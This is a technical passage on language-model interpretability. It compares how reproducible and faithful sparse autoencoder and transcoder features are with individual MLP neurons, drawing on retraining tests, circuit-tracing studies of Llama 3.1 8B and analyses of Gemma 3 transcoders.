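A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never come that close, so chance matches are not a concern. But the rule can miss structure that two runs have in common. Suppose three features in one run have the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and three in another run have

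$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2)$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Yet no cosine similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so the rule finds no shared feature.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features spanned fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned was largely the same in every run.

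Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Unstable features also mattered less to the model. Because unstable features are less active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and still saw much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. More training reduced the number of unstable features only up to a point, and at 10 billion tokens they still made up about 8% of the dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features.

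Retraining can expose a failure that automated labels miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the labels could still score well.

### Transcoders at five widths

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the retraining test to per-layer transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. At each width, they trained two TopK transcoders from different seeds, each with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run.

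| Width, one layer | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1.05 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

A dictionary 32 times as wide thus had only 2.2 times as many recurring features. Reconstruction error usually keeps falling as width increases over such a range, so much of the improvement probably comes from features that another run would not reproduce.

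Limited training may exaggerate the effect. These transcoders all trained on about 490 million tokens, so the average feature was active on roughly 960,000 tokens in the narrowest transcoder and 30,000 in the widest. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs for Pythia, and it might do the same here.

The number of recurring features also depends on the activation function. With 262,144 features, a pair of JumpReLU transcoders had about 67,000 recurring features, compared with 28,000 for TopK transcoders trained with the same code. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the large JumpReLU group, and it makes the slow growth in the table harder to generalize.

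### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons pass the retraining test automatically, because they are part of the model. The usual objection to using neurons is that their circuits are too large and too hard to interpret. In the subject–verb agreement tests by Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits were far larger than circuits of SAE features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons by their effect on the choice between two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all others to their average activations. With $m$ for the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb, they measured how much of the model's preference survived:

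$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no circuit})}$$

They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and checking that the preference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These neuron circuits matched circuits made of SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could also include error terms.

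Two changes made the neuron circuits this small. The first was to measure neurons inside the MLP layer, before its second matrix. Earlier comparisons had used the individual numbers in the layer's output as their "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, the second matrix turns 14,336 neuron activations into an output vector of 4,096 numbers, and a single active neuron can change all of them. A circuit built from the output therefore needs many nodes to describe that neuron's effect. Inside the layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give individual neurons particular roles. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

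The second change was a better attribution rule. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs one backward pass. Like the local replacement model, it freezes attention patterns and normalization. It also needs a rule for the MLP neurons, which in this model multiply two readings of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$:

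$$a = g\,s(g)\,u$$

Here $s(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $g$. RelP treats it as a constant. For $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, $s(g)$ is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. Multiplying each reading by its slope then gives contributions of 5.28 from $g$ and 5.28 from $u$, which sum to twice the activation. RelP therefore halves each contribution to 2.64, so that they sum to the activation.

Arora and colleagues also looked in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the two-step circuit that researchers at Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups: Dallas, "state", Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas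 neurons, for example, the model named capitals of other states.

One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had a similar role in other questions. In most of 50 questions of this kind, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The neurons' descriptions don't fit their groups perfectly. The Dallas group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and "say Austin" includes one for words ending in "un". The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand and chose the strength of each intervention from a range of $-4$ to 4 times the original activation. So although the circuit is good evidence that individual neurons can represent recognizable steps, it doesn't show that a person could have read those steps directly from the 257 neurons.

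### Why transcoders beat neurons in an earlier comparison

Ameisen and colleagues had found that both CLTs and per-layer transcoders performed much better than neurons on every measure. But they selected the neurons differently, by choosing one cutoff for the whole model and setting every neuron with a lower activation to zero. This keeps the most active neurons, whether or not they affect the answer. Arora and colleagues point out that the study did not report the simplest alternative, running the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of CLT features.

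A single cutoff can also be too high for some layers. In Qwen3 models, typical neuron activations grow about tenfold from the early to the late layers, so a cutoff that suits late layers removes nearly everything in early ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest neurons in each layer.

At first, this did not help on Gemma 3 4B, where the selected neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than a constant guess. The researchers then trained one matrix per layer to correct the output without changing which neurons were active. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

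In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained did not.

The tests also used different tasks. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a sparse set of neurons reproduces a model's behavior on varied text, while Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind one grammatical choice in sentences built from templates. The second task is much easier, so neurons that do well on it can still be a poor replacement for whole MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues themselves wrote that tracing with neurons can produce useful insights.

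On standard benchmarks, the gap between neurons and learned features is small. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with transcoder features at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On an automated interpretability test, the transcoder scored 0.79 and the neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons per token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. One annotator, who did not know where the units came from, examined 50 of each kind and could find no clear pattern in 23 of the transcoder features, 32 of the neurons from the ten-neuron version and 36 of the ordinary neurons.

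The two methods scored similarly but found mostly different units. For 66% of the transcoder's 16,384 features, the closest neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity below 0.3, and only 3.2% matched a neuron above 0.9. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't use.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

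The result changes if researchers count how often features are active instead of how many the dictionary contains. Shabalin and Piotrowski define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis.

Shabalin and Piotrowski need an input direction for each neuron before they can apply this definition to neurons that multiply two readings. At high activations, $s(g)$ is close to 1, so the activation is roughly $g \times u$. It is strongly positive when both readings are large and positive, and strongly negative when $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative. The input direction is therefore the sum of the two reading directions in the first case and their difference in the second. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so they count each neuron as two units. Layer 22 of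 Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and thus 20,480 units, close to the 22,000 recurring features in the widest transcoder.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. The following figures are for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,144 features, two-thirds of the way through each model, using a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations |
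|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.7, neuron features accounted for more than half of all activations in seven of 13 open dictionaries, averaged over the second half of each model's layers. The lowest share was 14%, for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuron features were usually rarer in early layers. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every dictionary tested except one, which had about 38%.

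A neuron feature behaves like a thresholded copy of its neuron. It is typically active about a third as often as the neuron, and the neuron's activation predicts very accurately when the feature is active.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP layer. An active feature with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ contributes the matrix $d\,e^{T}$, so the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of a part from neuron features and a part from the other features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The part from neuron features also reached about 0.3, while the part from the other features reached only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of the larger Gemma 3 models.

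This is evidence against the other features, but not proof that they are wrong. As Olah noted, a description can be correct without matching the whole Jacobian if concepts share neurons.

In the TopK transcoders, neuron features made up 7,600 of the 9,800 features that recurred across seeds at the smallest width, but only 10,500 of the 22,000 at the largest. In the JumpReLU pair they were a small minority, about 13,000 compared with 67,000 recurring features. Whether recurring features are mostly neurons therefore depends on how researchers train the transcoder.

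### Starting weights and initialization from neurons

Many TopK features stay close to their random starting directions. In a transcoder with 262,144 features, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and its starting direction was 0.48 for features that did not match a neuron and close to zero for those that did.

Leftover randomness makes it harder for features to match across seeds. Suppose a feature's encoder keeps a cosine similarity of $c$ with its starting direction, and training adds exactly the same new component in both runs. The two starting directions are almost at right angles, so the finished encoders have a cosine similarity of about

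$$1 - c^2$$

For $c = 0.48$ this is 0.77, just enough to count as recurring. For $c = 0.8$, a value that many features exceeded, it is 0.36, which is too low. So some features may fail the test even though both runs learned the same thing. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting directions, which may help explain why so many more of them recurred.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried initializing each encoder direction to a randomly chosen neuron's input direction plus a little noise. They set the decoders to zero and trained as usual. After training, 92% of the encoders still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also converged faster and left fewer dead features.

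With 32 active features per token, the unexplained variance rose only from 19.5% to 20.9%, and the predictions were slightly closer to the original model's. Two dictionaries with very different encoder directions can therefore fit the same layer almost equally well. Good reconstruction is not enough to determine which set of directions is correct, and researchers who start from neurons partly assume the answer in advance.

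### Line length and addition

Researchers at Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the number of characters in a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages from *Pride and Prejudice* to different widths. At layer 20, seven of the eight features with the clearest peaks followed the activity of a single neuron, and most of the seven also matched that neuron's weights. In a broader search across all layers, only 27 of the 142 features that passed a looser test for a peak were neuron features.

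Addition allows a causal test of both neurons and features, because either can be removed and the change in accuracy measured. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public dictionary of 131,072 features for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write mainly to the same small subspace as the neurons. Removing the output of all 87 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

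Of these 87 features, 63 closely matched the output direction of one of the neurons. Removing only these 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 do seem to carry some information that matters once the others are gone.

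### What transcoders add

Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at reconstruction, and their features are easier to interpret at weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a new passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but its accuracy dropped noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples is therefore more likely to be wrong on an ordinary prompt than one based on a transcoder feature's strongest examples.

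Transcoders also represent specific phrases that have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons.

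The figure depends on the type of transcoder. For Qwen3-4B, it was 21.7% with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with an ordinary TopK one. Several neurons together can also detect word pairs, since a classifier that used eight neurons was almost always right. On 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

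A prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can separate mixed meanings. At layer 22, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons on the Russian word. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red", and it built them from several neurons. The output direction of one is approximately

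$$0.68\,n_{\text{red/transparent}} + 0.38\,n_{\text{color}} + 0.15\,n_{\text{rid/rig/rip}} + 0.09\,n_{\text{R}}$$

where each $n$ is the output direction of one neuron. This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder was less helpful on this prompt. One of its features was a neuron feature with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents word pairs or "red" as single units.

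### How far the neuron results extend

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters whose MLP layers use all their neurons on every token, and mainly from per-layer transcoders. The retraining test covered only one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two CLTs, both narrow. They suspect that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, because the features that write most to later layers are the least like neurons.

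The Jacobian comparison covers only very small changes to the input. A feature that matches the original layer on this comparison could still predict the wrong result when a researcher switches it off, and a feature that matches poorly could still predict the effect of a large intervention well.

Transcoders can also miss many of the neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its neurons on each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features could give almost every neuron one feature for positive activations and one for negative. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a transcoder, it represented only 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when they initialized it from the neurons. They recommend against using transcoders of the usual widths on these models.
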